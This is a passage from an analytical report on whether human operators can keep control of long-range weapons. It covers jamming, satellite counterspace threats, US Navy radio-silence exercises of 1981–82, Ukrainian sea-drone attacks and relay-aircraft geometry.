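The paper's abstract gives the figure of 38.5 square km but doesn't mention Taiwan or 935 jammers. The 935 figure, which made the headlines, comes from dividing Taiwan's area, about 36,000 square km, by 38.5.

The smaller number also seems to come from a simple calculation, the area of a circle as wide as the 7 km grid spacing, which is π × 3.5², or 38.5 square km. A circle 5 km across has an area of 19.6 square km, which would mean about 1,830 jammers for Taiwan, close to the reported 2,000. So the team appears to credit each jammer with a circle that just touches the circles around it.

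Circles that touch without overlapping on a square grid cover only π/4 of the area, or 79%. Covering all of Taiwan would take overlapping circles, about 1,130 of them even in a honeycomb, the most efficient pattern. Noise from several jammers might add up to fill some of the gaps, since the model counts their combined effect. Still, 935 looks like a minimum, even before accounting for mountains and signal losses.

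Gaps in the jamming that would hardly help an internet user could be enough for a weapon. A drone flying at 180 km/h takes 140 seconds to travel 7 km, and on an average course it would spend about 30 of those seconds in gaps. Sending a snapshot would take only eight seconds, even over a link as slow as the one planned for CODE. If the terminal could reconnect quickly enough, an operator could still approve a target.

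### From an island to an ocean

At the density of the best case, the number of jammers grows in proportion to the area:

| Area to cover | Size | Jammers in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 36,000 km² | 935 |
| Part of the Taiwan Strait, 150 by 300 km | 45,000 km² | about 1,170 |
| Open ocean, 1,000 by 1,000 km | 1,000,000 km² | about 26,000 |
| A circle of 30 km radius around a group of ships | 2,830 km² | about 73 |

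A thousand kilometres is less than half the distance from Taiwan to Guam, so the square of ocean in the table is not an extreme case. Its 26,000 jammers all have to be in the air at the same time. If each one spent half its time on station and the rest in transit or under repair, China would need 52,000. No country has nearly that many aircraft that can carry a 400-watt jammer at an altitude of 20 km. Covering Taiwan and the nearest part of the Strait would take about 2,100 jammers, which is at least imaginable for a country with China's industry.

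Ukraine's front has dense jamming without any such fleet. RUSI counted roughly one large system per 10 km there, which comes to about 150 for 1,500 km of front, plus a small one for each platoon. Those numbers are manageable because a front is a line, so the number of jammers needed grows only with its length. Over ocean it grows with area, so doubling the sides of a square takes four times as many. The jammers in Ukraine also sit on the ground near troops who are already there, and they work against short-range radio links that pass close by. The middle of the Philippine Sea has no land to put jammers on, and a weapon can approach from any side.

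### Jamming only around the ships

However, a fleet can let weapons keep their links for a thousand kilometres and cut those links only near the ships, so it doesn't need to jam the whole ocean. The last row of the table therefore matters most. Seventy-three jammers is still a lot of aircraft to keep above a moving fleet, but ships can carry jammers themselves. A destroyer's generators produce megawatts, thousands of times the output of the study's best jammer.

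The Strategist's *Lesson from Ukraine* (2025) makes a similar case for land bases, arguing that jamming suits the western Pacific because American and Taiwanese forces would have to defend a few concentrated sites, such as Guam and the Kadena air base on Okinawa. In Ukraine, eight to a dozen emitters costing a few million dollars can protect a city, and one set reportedly diverted all six Russian Kinzhal missiles fired at Starokostiantyniv. The writer discloses paid work for a company that supports that jammer. These systems block satellite navigation, whose signals are far weaker than those of a communications link, so the Ukrainian example shows that local jamming is affordable but not that it would cut a weapon off from its operator.

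A ship has the same handicap as a jammer on land, since it sits below or beside an antenna that points at the sky. To allow for this, the jamming formula needs one more term:

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)² / A

A is how many times more sensitive the weapon's antenna is in the satellite's direction than in the ship's. If A is 1,000, the satellite is 500 km away and the ship's jammer has ten times the satellite's effective power, the noise equals the signal when the jammer is 50 km away. At any other distance, the ratio of noise to signal is (50 / d_J)², with d_J in kilometres.

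The table covers a low-flying weapon's approach from 34 km, the distance at which the ship's mast comes over the horizon. It uses the spread-spectrum gains calculated earlier for a 50-megahertz band, which are 10 for video and 1,000 for short messages.

| Distance to the ship | Noise compared with signal | What still gets through to the weapon | Time left at 900 km/h | Time left at 180 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
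| 34 km | 2 times | Video and messages | 2 min 16 s | 11 min 20 s |
| 16 km | 10 times | Messages; video is at its limit | 64 s | 5 min 20 s |
| 5 km | 100 times | Messages only | 20 s | 1 min 40 s |
| 1.6 km | 1,000 times | Messages are at their limit | 6 s | 32 s |

A link without spread-spectrum coding would work normally until the ship's mast came into view, when the noise would already be twice as strong as the signal. The operator would therefore lose contact with the weapon at about the time its camera first showed the ships.

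A person can still choose the ship only if the operator can recognise the right one before the link fails. By the earlier estimate, tracking software could stay locked on to a large landing ship from about 20 km. In this example, a link with enough capacity and protection for video lasts until 16 km, so the operator has 4 km in which to mark the ship. If the jammer is four times as strong, the same link fails at 32 km, before the operator can mark the ship. After that, only short messages and still images might get through. The real values of A and of the jammer's power could easily differ from these by more than a factor of four, so the calculation can't show whether a person could still choose the ship.

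The fleet can extend its jamming range by putting a jammer on a helicopter. At 3,000 m, the jammer can reach a weapon flying at 10 m from almost 240 km away, and when the weapon gets close, the noise comes from above, where the weapon's antenna is most sensitive. But any ship or helicopter that transmits powerful noise also reveals its location. A weapon that homes on noise can follow the signal without a link, but it then heads for the loudest emitter rather than a ship that a person picked.

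### Attacking the satellites

China could also try to cut links across a whole ocean by attacking satellites and the ground equipment that runs them. Such counterspace operations range from temporary jamming to destruction. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), a survey of public information on 13 countries, finds that many are developing destructive weapons but that only non-destructive ones have been used in active conflicts.

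There is little public evidence about Chinese jamming. The foundation's report, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026), says China likely has significant means of jamming navigation and communications satellites, but finds "no public evidence of their active use in military operations". The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, updated in July 2026, goes further, saying that China regularly holds exercises with jammers against satellite communications and GPS, and may be developing jammers against the protected extremely-high-frequency links that American forces keep for their most important messages. The Space Force has access to intelligence that outside analysts lack, but it also has an interest in presenting the threat as serious.

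The methods differ in how much ocean they would affect:

- Jamming the uplink. The Chinese study jams the downlink, from satellite to terminal, which affects only the terminals near a jammer. Noise aimed up at the satellite can drown out every user in the area its receiver is listening to, even if the jammer is hundreds of kilometres away. Near the weapon, this would block the pictures it sends back but not the commands sent to it.
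- Blinding. China has ground-based lasers that can dazzle or damage satellite sensors, according to the Space Force. This leaves the datalink alone but takes away pictures of where the enemy's ships are, so weapons would set out with older information.
- Cyberattack. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled ground terminals of the satellite company Viasat. Samson and Brett (2026), in *The Counterspace Surge*, count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in that war up to March 2025, from both sides.
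- Attacks on ground stations. Satellites connect to the rest of a military network through antennas on the ground, which missiles and saboteurs can reach far more easily than anything in orbit.
- Destruction. In 2007 China hit one of its own old weather satellites with a missile at an altitude of 865 km. Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) puts the result at 3,536 trackable pieces of debris. The Space Force says that the missile has since become an operational system against satellites in low orbit.

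Destroying satellites is an inefficient way to disable a large constellation. A military that depends on five large communications satellites loses a fifth of its capacity with one hit, whereas removing a tenth of Starlink would take about 1,000 hits. In *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems* (Werner, 2026), the Space Force's Ron Lerch argues that a missile worth millions of dollars is too expensive to use on one satellite out of a thousand. He is more worried about high-power microwave weapons, which could fire repeatedly, and about drones that flood an area with radio noise, as in the Chinese study.

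Constellations make uplink jamming harder in the same way. An attacker can keep one large dish pointed at a geostationary satellite, which stays in the same place in the sky. To jam satellites in low orbit, the attacker has to track every one that could serve the area and switch to new ones every few minutes. According to EurAsian Times' *China Simulates Starlink Blackout Over Taiwan*, a Chinese simulation from January 2025 tested a different method and found that 99 Chinese satellites, perhaps carrying lasers or microwave weapons, could approach about 1,400 Starlink satellites within 12 hours. That is about 14 targets each, but the simulation covered only getting close to the satellites, not disabling them.

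Debris gives China another reason not to destroy satellites. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation argued on a panel in CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) that debris has so far deterred countries from destroying each other's satellites, because it would foul orbits they want to use. China's stake in those orbits is growing, and by June 2026 it had launched 368 satellites for two large communications constellations of its own. The Center for Global Security Research (2025), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, sees China moving toward methods that do no physical damage, partly to limit escalation. A government losing a war might be less deterred by debris. Clayton Swope of CSIS thinks this might already be true of Russia, because it has less invested in space.

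Having thousands of satellites helps much less against attacks on what the whole network depends on. In January 2026 Iran sent false GPS signals to Starlink terminals, which could then no longer determine their location, and much of the population lost its connection until a fix arrived. Samson told the panel that she would not have expected such an attack to work. Ukraine got SpaceX to help keep Russian troops off the network, which shows how much control the company has over who can connect. The Starlink outage that interrupted the US Navy's tests of drone boats happened without any enemy action.

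## Radio silence at sea: the US Navy's concealed carrier exercises of 1981 and 1982

A fleet under emission control cuts its own communication links to hide its position before an enemy can jam them. If radio silence cuts off an operator as thoroughly as jamming does, the first step of the argument holds even where jamming fails. In 1981 and 1982 the US Navy tested radio silence against the Soviet Union's actual surveillance system, with pilots doing work that planners now want to give to drones.

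### How listeners locate a ship

A receiver with a directional antenna measures the direction a signal comes from. One bearing gives only a line on the chart, but a second receiver somewhere else gives another line, and the ship is near the point where they cross. Each line may be off to the side by about

e ≈ d × ε

where d is the distance to the ship and ε is the error of the bearing in radians. At 500 km, an error of one degree (0.0175 radians) moves the line by about 9 km. Two such lines crossing at right angles narrow the ship down to some 300 square km. If they cross at only 20 degrees, the patch is three times as large. More receivers shrink it, and so does comparing arrival times, since a microsecond's difference means that one path is 300 m longer than the other.

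The alternative is to search by eye. Andy Pico, who directed aircraft in the 1982 exercise and described it on the website NavWeaps, suggests drawing a half-circle with a radius of 600 nautical miles around the coast that a carrier threatens. This covers about 1.9 million square km. A single careless transmission can cut the search area by a factor of several thousand, at least until the ship moves.

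The horizon limits how far away most listeners can detect a ship's radio. By the formula given earlier, an aircraft at 10,000 m can pick up a ship's mast antenna from about 430 km. High-frequency radio can carry across an ocean because it bounces off the upper atmosphere. Encryption hides a message's contents but not its transmitter. In 1981 it did not reliably hide the contents of the American fleet's messages either, because John Walker, a former sailor, had been passing cipher material to the KGB since 1967.

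American ships commonly use four grades of emission control: Delta (normal operation), Charlie (no radars or radios that would identify the type of ship), Bravo (only a few authorised transmissions) and Alpha (no transmissions at all). Solomon (2013) points out in *Maritime Deception and Concealment* that emission control does not have to mean complete silence. Tightly focused beams and relays that are hard to intercept can keep some command links open, though with much less bandwidth. Commanders also varied the grade by the hour, tightening it when Soviet listening satellites were due overhead.

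### Eighty-three ships past Iceland

In August and September 1981, during the Ocean Venture 81 exercises, a fleet of 83 American, British, Canadian and Norwegian ships led by the carrier *Eisenhower* sailed through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain without the Soviet Union detecting them. Fischer (1997) writes in the CIA monograph *A Cold War Conundrum* that the ships kept radio silence, jammed radars and sent out false radar signals. They eluded a radar satellite that the Soviet Union had launched to find them. Solomon adds that they reportedly used a passing hurricane as cover.

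The concealment lasted only until the ships came within reach of Soviet reconnaissance planes, which could identify them but at first could not track them. Fischer does not say how many days the ships went undetected. A cruiser and three other ships later spent nine days off the Kola Peninsula, home of the Soviet Northern Fleet, but he does not say that they were hidden there.

Fischer bases his account on a book by the journalist Gregory Vistica, which he considers accurate on this point. How the carriers fared was controversial at the time. According to *Article Critical of Carriers Stamped 'Secret' by Navy*, a press report from the period, Senators Hart and Cohen disagreed over the Navy's briefing on the exercise while the Senate was considering money for two more carriers.

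### The *Midway* group in the North Pacific

The 1982 exercise, NORPAC 82, is a better test of silence because one carrier hid while another did not. Pico recalls that the *Midway* group crossed the ocean with its radars and radios off, except for surface-search radars identical to those on merchant ships. The ships spread out at random, followed shipping lanes while staying out of sight of other vessels, and showed lights at night that made them look like freighters or cruise liners. Crews limited aircraft maintenance to prevent accidental transmissions.

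Aircraft took off, flew their missions and landed in radio silence. Deck crews can direct launches with hand signals and lights, and pilots can judge the final approach from a lit glide-path indicator. The hard part is finding the ship again, so pilots have to know before take-off where it will be when they return. *Midway*'s aircraft practised full strikes in the exact opposite direction from the real targets and stayed below the Soviet radar horizon. An E-2, the carrier's radar plane, circled with its radar off and only received signals.

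By Pico's account, the group operated like this for four days within strike range of Soviet bases without the Soviet side noticing. *Midway*'s fighters then deliberately revealed the group's presence by intercepting Soviet bombers on their way to the other carrier, *Enterprise*. For another four days the Soviets knew the group was there, but their aircraft, ships and submarines could not locate it. The E-2 now used its radar, but far from the ship, so searchers who drew a circle around the plane looked in the wrong place. Returning aircraft gathered at a false position and flew the last stretch low and silent.

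These figures come from one participant writing years afterwards. The official record supports parts of the story. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Enterprise VIII (CVAN-65)* places both groups about 300 miles from the Soviet submarine base at Petropavlovsk and says that *Enterprise* was under heavy surveillance from 23 September. Backfire bombers scouted both groups on 30 September and 2 October. The Christian Science Monitor's *US says Soviet bombers ran mock attack on fleet* (1982) reported that eight of them had flown simulated missile attacks on the two carriers. The timing fits Pico's account that *Midway* stopped hiding and joined *Enterprise* after the second four days. But the ship history does not confirm that *Midway* had been undetected, and *Enterprise*, sailing openly, had been the target of several mock raids a day.

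Real Soviet forces responded to the exercises, according to *Oceans Ventured*, The Submarine Review's review of a memoir by John Lehman, who was Navy secretary at the time. This matters because exercises usually make the side that designs them look good. Lehman also said in a CIMSEC interview, *Winning the Cold War at Sea with Reagan-Era Navy Secretary John Lehman*, that the early exercises were meant as a signal to Moscow. That purpose gave the Navy a reason to let its successes become known.

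A silent carrier is hard to tell from other ships. Solomon's *Deception and the Backfire Bomber* quotes Tokarev, a former Soviet officer, who recalled at least two cases in which an oiler or supply ship posed as the carrier in the middle of a formation while the real carrier sailed alone. Because of this uncertainty, Soviet commanders wanted someone to get close enough to see the carrier before they fired, and were prepared to sacrifice bombers to do so. A weapon choosing its own target would have faced the same false lights and merchant radars.

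### Silence in a Pacific war

The Navy has returned to these methods. The Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC) describes being "hard-to-find" as a tenet of the Navy's current fighting concept, but lists basic work still to do, including deciding which headquarters office is responsible for staffing, training and equipping the fleet for it. A June 2023 U.S. Naval Institute article warned that video conferences, email and telephone calls had left staffs and crews ill-prepared to work without them. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Angevine's history of the Navy's earlier practice, suggests that the Cold War principles may still work for a force threatened by anti-ship ballistic missiles. However, hiding has become harder in one respect, because Soviet satellites passed over at known times, while today's large constellations leave fewer gaps in which to move unseen.

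Uncrewed craft make radio silence even harder to keep if they need constant supervision. The blog Navy Matters (2025) argues that uncrewed vessels would give away a task force's position, because they cannot analyse what their sensors pick up and have to stream everything to a control ship. The claim that they cannot analyse sensor data is too strong, since cheap drones in Ukraine already process their own video. But the objection holds for any craft that a person steers by continuous video, and it gives a navy a reason to want more software aboard even if nobody is jamming.

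### A captain aboard, or only software

Emission control worked in 1982 because people on each ship could act without asking. Under the doctrine Solomon describes as "command by negation", a captain carries out the commander's announced intentions on his own initiative, and the commander steps in only to stop him. Crews also rehearse responses to situations they can foresee.

Software can store rehearsed responses, but it handles unforeseen events poorly because programmers can write exceptions only for emergencies they have thought of. One night, in bad weather, a man in the *Midway* force fell overboard less than 200 nautical miles (370 km) from a Soviet airfield. Someone had to weigh his life against the secrecy of the operation. The ships launched helicopters, searched actively and talked over open voice radio until they had rescued him. No Soviet aircraft was high enough to hear them.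 By the horizon formula, a plane over that airfield would have needed to fly above about 7,000 m to pick up signals from a ship's mast antenna.

Even so, a silent drone can pursue a ship that a person chose before launch, just as *Midway*'s pilots flew without a link toward objectives that others had assigned. But the drone has no pilot aboard to look at the objective and decide that something is wrong.

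### Orders that need no answer

Receiving a signal does not reveal the receiver the way sending one does, so a distant station can transmit orders at set times to ships or weapons that never reply. Solomon notes that Japan did this in 1941, sending daily broadcasts from home stations to the fleet as it sailed silently toward Pearl Harbor. *Midway*'s E-2 similarly sent its radar picture by datalink to silent ships, though over a shorter distance. The transmitter can be ashore, on a satellite or on a relay aircraft, so locating it reveals little about where the fleet is.

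For a weapon, one-way broadcast preserves some kinds of human control and removes others:

| What a person wants to do | Weapon only listens | Weapon also sends short bursts | Continuous video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the weapon | Yes, without confirmation | Yes, with confirmation | Yes |
| Send a newer position or another target | Yes, without confirmation | Yes, with confirmation | Yes |
| Check the target through the weapon's sensor | No | From still images | Yes |
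| Steer the final approach | No | No | Yes |

A recall is the easiest message to get through. A position accurate to 100 m takes fewer than 40 bits, and an order with a position, course, time and authentication code might take 300. Sent at 100 bits per second over the 50-megahertz band used in the earlier examples, the order has a spread-spectrum gain of 500,000. In the example of a ship jamming a satellite link, a missile flying at 900 km/h could still receive the complete order if transmission began when the missile was about 800 m from the ship, roughly three seconds before impact, unless the noise overloaded the receiver.

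The commander, though, would base a recall on other information, such as a satellite picture or a report from a patrol aircraft. If the missile has locked on to a ferry and no other source shows this, the commander will not know to recall it.

The weapon also cannot distinguish a jammed recall from one that was never sent, so its designers have to decide what it does when it receives no message. If it attacks by default, jamming removes the human veto. If it attacks only on a fresh order, a person keeps control, but the enemy can stop the attack by jamming that order. Command by negation is the first arrangement, and it is much riskier with a missile than with a captain, because a captain can see the ferry.

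### Talking without being heard

Several kinds of link can carry a picture back without giving much away.

A narrow beam sends most of its energy toward the receiver. A half-metre dish at 30 gigahertz has a beam about 1.4 degrees wide, or 1 km across at a distance of 40 km. Some energy leaks out to the sides. If this leakage is a thousand times weaker than the beam, a listener who could detect the beam from 400 km has to come within about 13 km to detect the leakage. The dish needs accurate pointing, which is easier on a boat or a large aircraft than on a small drone in rough air.

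A laser beam is narrower still, and one with a spread of a tenth of a milliradian is only 10 m wide after 100 km. But cloud and fog block lasers, and a fleet in hiding looks for bad weather. The hurricane that covered the ships in 1981 would have cut any laser links between them.

Short bursts give the listener less time. A 300-bit status report lasts six milliseconds at 50 kilobits per second, and the compressed image discussed earlier lasts eight seconds. But German submarines in the Second World War kept their reports to well under a minute, and Allied escorts still learned to take a bearing in that time. Modern receivers that record a whole band at once can catch much shorter signals. Spread-spectrum coding helps hide the burst in background noise, though Solomon expects that an enemy may eventually learn to extract such signals, and advises holding some of these methods in reserve. He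 thinks they allow a little more transmission during emission control but doubts that they can replace it.

The secrecy the link needs also depends on who is transmitting. A ship that steers its missile by radio can reveal its position and endanger its crew. If an operator ashore takes over through a satellite, the ship can stay silent. The missile's replies then reveal only the missile, which the target's radar can detect anyway in the last 34 km of a low approach. A passive seeker, which only listens or looks, would keep the missile quieter for longer, but by the time it can send a picture of the target, silence may no longer help much.

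## Remote control at long range: Black Sea naval drones and relay aircraft

Ukraine has fought much of its war at sea with weapons that operators ashore steer by satellite. The main weapons are uncrewed surface vessels, small explosive boats that cross hundreds of kilometres of the Black Sea. This campaign provides more evidence than any other on whether distance alone prevents human control.

### How an operator steers a boat

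Ukraine has two main families of boats. Its military intelligence agency uses the Magura, and its Security Service (SBU) uses the Sea Baby. The Magura V5 rises only half a metre above the waterline, carries 320 kg and can travel 450 nautical miles (about 830 km). According to Janes' *Eurosatory 2024 Ukraine displays life size model of Magura USV*, its link is either a satellite terminal such as Starlink or a mesh radio with a repeater in the air. Control by satellite works roughly like this:

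1. A camera on the boat films the water ahead.
2. An antenna on the deck sends the video to a satellite, which passes it down to a ground station and on to the operators.
3. The operators steer by the picture, and their commands travel back by the same route.
4. Near the target they pick a ship, often choose which part of it to hit, and hold the boat on course until impact.

The satellites' low orbit keeps the delay short. A signal sent up to a geostationary satellite and back down, plus the reply, travels about 143,000 km and takes almost half a second. In that time, a Magura at its top speed of 78 km/h moves about 10 m, twice its length. Through a satellite 500 km up, the same exchange takes under a hundredth of a second, and processing and the ground network add a few hundredths more.

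The naval analyst H I Sutton argues in RUSI's *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine’s Success in the Black Sea* that fast two-way satellite links were the main technical reason for the campaign's success. Starlink and Kymeta, another satellite system seen on the boats, let a person steer and choose targets throughout the mission. Ukraine could therefore start attacking before anyone had written software to replace the operator. Sutton doubts that the boats would have been nearly as effective a few years earlier, before such links were available.

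The operators need not be near the coast. In an attack on the Crimean Bridge, the crew steered the drones from Kyiv, more than 900 km away, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *SeaBaby UAVs used special communications to avoid relying on Starlink* (2023). Others work from a van full of screens, and RBC-Ukraine's *Drone that changed naval warfare* (2025) reports that such command posts can operate while moving.

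### From Sevastopol to Sochi

Ukraine keeps its launch sites secret, so the distances below are estimates of the shortest sea route from Odesa.

| Date | Target | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Frigate *Admiral Makarov*, Sevastopol | 300 km | Link failed 70 km short; no hits |
| October 2022 | Sevastopol harbour | 300 km | Hit the *Admiral Makarov* and a minesweeper |
| July 2023 | Crimean Bridge | 600 km | Damaged the road bridge |
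| August 2023 | Landing ship *Olenegorsky Gornyak*, near Novorossiysk | 650 km | Seriously damaged |
| January 2024 | Missile corvette *Ivanovets*, western Crimea | 230 km | Sunk |
| February 2024 | Landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov*, southern Crimea | 360 km | Sunk |
| September 2026 | Port of Sochi | 820 km | First sea-drone strike there |

*Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi* (Altman, 2026) treats the Sochi strike as a sign of the campaign's growing reach. Sochi is near the limit of the older Magura V5's range, but newer boats go farther. The SBU gives the latest Sea Baby a range of 1,500 km, which is more than the Black Sea's east-west width of about 1,175 km.

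In November 2026 a Russian warship exploded in the Libyan port of Benghazi. Ukrainian boats of a type that the SBU calls Sea Baby II almost certainly carried out the attack, according to Covert Shores' *Ukrainian USV Linked To Attack On Russian warship Identified* (2026). If people in Kyiv steered them, the control link spanned about 2,200 km, somewhat less than the distance from Guam to Taiwan. But Covert Shores identified the boat from a photograph, which doesn't show where its operators were.

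The boats have driven most of Russia's major warships out of Sevastopol, but they are far from reliable. Sutton estimates that ten boats are lost for every ship destroyed. He doesn't break the losses down by cause, so the ratio doesn't show how many boats were lost because a communications link failed.

Many of the targets were in port, at anchor or close to a base, where stored coordinates would have been useful. Others were moving and shooting. In Ukrainian footage, operators steer toward the splash of the last shell, which spoils the gunners' next correction. An operator with live video can steer this way against a moving ship without the boat selecting a target, so a moving target requires the boat to make its own selection only where the link is already lost.

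### The night the link stopped near Crimea

Ukraine's first naval drone mission failed because the boats lost their Starlink connection. The prototypes left for Sevastopol on the night of 16–17 September 2022. Kyiv Post reports that some broke down and sank or destroyed themselves on the way, but five, each carrying 108 kg of TNT, got to about 70 km from the harbour before the connection stopped.

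Accounts of the cause differ. Participants said that the connection halted abruptly, which Euromaidan Press' *UP* (2024) presents as proof that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, blocked it. According to DW, Musk said that SpaceX had never activated Starlink in that region, and that he refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol because he feared making the company complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage within 100 km of Crimea. According to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*, Isaacson later corrected this, writing that the Ukrainians had only thought the coverage reached that far. The abrupt loss doesn't settle the matter, because a boat leaving the coverage area would lose its link abruptly whether the limit had been set an hour earlier or months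 earlier.

There is firmer evidence that Musk cut coverage elsewhere. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that he had a senior engineer switch off coverage later that month in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake (Reuters report in Insurance Journal, 2025).

In both cases, the company that owned the link decided where it would work, and no enemy jamming was involved. More autonomy would have been one way to reduce dependence on the company. At full speed the boats were less than an hour from the harbour, and simple navigation software could have brought them to its entrance. Getting past the barriers and finding one frigate among the moored ships would have required a human operator or a much better seeker.

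Ukraine looked for other links. The SBU says it gave the Sea Baby a special connection, set up with help from volunteers, so that the boat would not depend on Starlink alone. Six weeks after the failure, remotely steered boats entered Sevastopol harbour and hit the frigate. A newer patrol boat, the Magura W6P, has a multichannel satellite system intended to keep it under control despite jamming, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new Magura W6P naval drone won’t kamikaze*.

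Russia has since had the same problem. SpaceX blocked Russian access to Starlink in February 2026 at Kyiv's request (Euromaidan Press, *Russia’s sea drones run on smuggled Starlink*). Serhiy Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as Flash who now advises Ukraine's defence ministry, said the block disrupted a large naval-drone campaign that Russia had been preparing for that year (Khomenko, *Losing Starlink Broke Down Russia’s Plans for Black Sea Drone Fleet Campaign*). Russian drone boats carrying illegally obtained Starlink terminals still attacked the Odesa region in June. Ukrainian forces destroyed all the boats, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine destroys Russian drone boats fitted with illicit Starlink terminals* (2026).

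After losing its main link, the Russian navy smuggled terminals rather than letting its boats find and attack targets on their own, even though Russia was reportedly already using the V2U on land. Four months is a short time to develop an autonomous boat, and Russia may still do it. Still, in what is close to a direct test of the argument's last step, the navy's first response was to restore the link.

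### Guns that recognise targets

Ukraine has also put more software aboard, though operators still run the boats from a van. In October 2025 the SBU showed journalists a Sea Baby with AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting (Blackburn, 2025, *Ukraine unveils upgraded 'Sea Baby' drone it says can strike anywhere*). One version carries a stabilised 14.5 mm machine gun with what Janes, citing the SBU, calls an auto-capture and target recognition system.

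Even without jamming, the gun needs software to keep it on target. If the boat rolls by one degree, the aim moves by about 17 m at a range of 1 km, and a person aiming by satellite would always be correcting for the previous wave because of the signal delay. The SBU hasn't said that the gun can open fire without an operator's order. On the comparable Magura V7, a separate operator probably works the turret, according to Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Reveals Capabilities of Magura v7 Marine Drones*.

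In September 2026 a Ukrainian naval drone with a remotely operated 12.7 mm gun destroyed a Russian one in what the Ukrainian navy called the first battle between naval drones (Nowakowsky (2026), in *'First-ever battle'*). Such fights may do more than distance to remove people from control of the weapons, because both boats are fast and a delay of even a second can decide who hits first.

Sutton saw clear signs that Ukraine was exploring automation of the "last mile" of attacks on ships, where jamming may interfere with the link. This would be terminal guidance, like that on the FPV drones. A naval drone can detect a ship more easily than it can identify one. The Magura W6P's radar can detect a ship from up to 30 km, though its low antenna may reduce that range. By the horizon formula, an antenna 2 m above the water has a line of sight to the top of a 25 m mast from about 26 km. At that distance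 the ship appears on the radar only as a dot, and a person still has to determine whether it is a frigate or a grain carrier.

### Two dozen boats off California

The US Navy has had trouble with the same satellite network in peacetime. In August 2025, a global Starlink outage cut off about two dozen uncrewed boats during a test off California. The boats, meant to strengthen American options in a war with China, drifted for almost an hour, according to internal documents described in the Reuters report *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (MarineLink, 2026). Connections had also been intermittent in tests during the preceding weeks, for reasons that were not immediately clear.

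A boat that loses its link to the operator can stop, circle, return home or continue along its route. Stopping is sensible in a test near a busy coast, but in a war it would make the boat an easy target, and any ship the operator had been following could get away.

Another weakness appeared in tests in April 2025, when controlling many vehicles at once used so much data that Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection, according to a Navy safety report. If each of 24 boats sends video at 5 megabits per second, the group needs 120 megabits per second, almost all of it going up to the satellites. If each sends only status reports and occasional pictures, at 50 kilobits per second, the group needs 1.2 megabits per second. Software that can follow a route and pick out the pictures worth sending therefore supports human control by making it easier for one crew to manage many boats.

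More links would have helped in August, provided they did not fail for the same reason. A link that is down 2% of the time is down for about 175 hours a year. Two such links, if they fail independently, are down together for only about three and a half hours a year. But a power fault on the boat or a jammer beside the target could cut both at once. The Navy's report also found problems with Silvus radios and a Viasat network system in the April tests, so having three suppliers did not guarantee a good connection.

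Commercial boats carry several kinds of link. The SeaTrac SP-48 has a line-of-sight radio, two cellular connections and a satellite link for areas beyond cellular range, according to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *SeaTrac SP-48 USV* (2025). In an emergency, a separate Iridium satellite device sends short messages about where the boat is and whether it still works. A similar channel could have carried an order such as "continue to point B and wait" to the Navy's boats, if they had the software to obey it.

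The outage therefore supports adding a second, slower link and improving the navigation software. It has little bearing on target selection, because the boats had stopped long before there was a target to choose. Bryan Clark, an autonomous-warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, thinks that Starlink's low cost and wide availability outweigh the risk of outages. His view is easier to accept for a surveillance mission, which can wait an hour, than for an attack on a fleet.

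Taiwan also has a political reason to want alternatives to SpaceX's satellite service. In 2024 Mike Gallagher, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Elon Musk with concerns that SpaceX was withholding service from American personnel on the island. SpaceX disputed this.

### How many relays a long route needs

An aircraft can relay the operator's signal to a drone without a satellite, because at altitude it has a line of sight to both. A mesh network relays signals through many radios. Each radio regularly broadcasts its identity to its neighbours and keeps a list of the radios it can reach, either directly or through those neighbours. Messages pass from radio to radio, and if one drops out, the others reroute messages along another path, if there is one.

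The radio horizon sets the minimum number of relays. A relay at 10,000 m can reach a drone flying at 10 m from up to about 425 km away, and one at 3,000 m can do so from up to about 239 km. Two relays can be farther apart because both are high, up to 824 km at 10,000 m and about 451 km at 3,000 m. The table gives the minimum number of relays for a 1,000 km route, with the operator's antenna also at 10 m.

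| Relay | Height | Reach to the drone | Relays needed | Relays needed if any one may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tethered drone above a ship | 150 m | 63 km | 10 | 20 |
| Medium-altitude drone | 3,000 m | 239 km | 3 | 6 |
| Aircraft at airliner height | 10,000 m | 425 km | 2 | 4 |
| High-altitude drone | 18,000 m | 566 km | 1 | 2 |

Riviera's *Tethered drones are being developed and tested* describes a real design for the tethered drone in the first row, which hovers up to 150 m above a moving vessel and draws power from the ship through its cable. One such ship could extend the reach of a group of boats around it, but a line of ten across 1,000 km of contested ocean would be an impractical way to control a drone.

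These are geometric limits, and real radios may lack the power to reach them. Aircraft also have to land, so if each one spends half its time on station, the fleet has to be twice as large as the table indicates.

Suppose two relays at 10,000 m stand 250 km and 750 km from the operator. If an enemy shoots down the far one, the near one still covers the first 675 km, and can extend that to 850 km by flying forward. If the enemy shoots down the near one, the operator can't reach the other, and loses contact with a low-flying drone about 26 km from the operator's antenna. At 600 km/h, the surviving relay needs about half an hour to fly back to where the operator can reach it, and the drone has to follow its last orders until then.

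Height also helps a relay survive. To serve a drone that is attacking a ship, a relay at 3,000 m has to come within 239 km of the ship. By most estimates, China's long-range naval air-defence missiles reach 200 to 300 km. At 10,000 m the relay can stay 400 km away, beyond the range of those missiles. Chinese fighters could still hunt it, and one of their air-to-air missiles, the PL-17, reportedly has a range of about 400 km. A relay is also easy to locate because it has to transmit.

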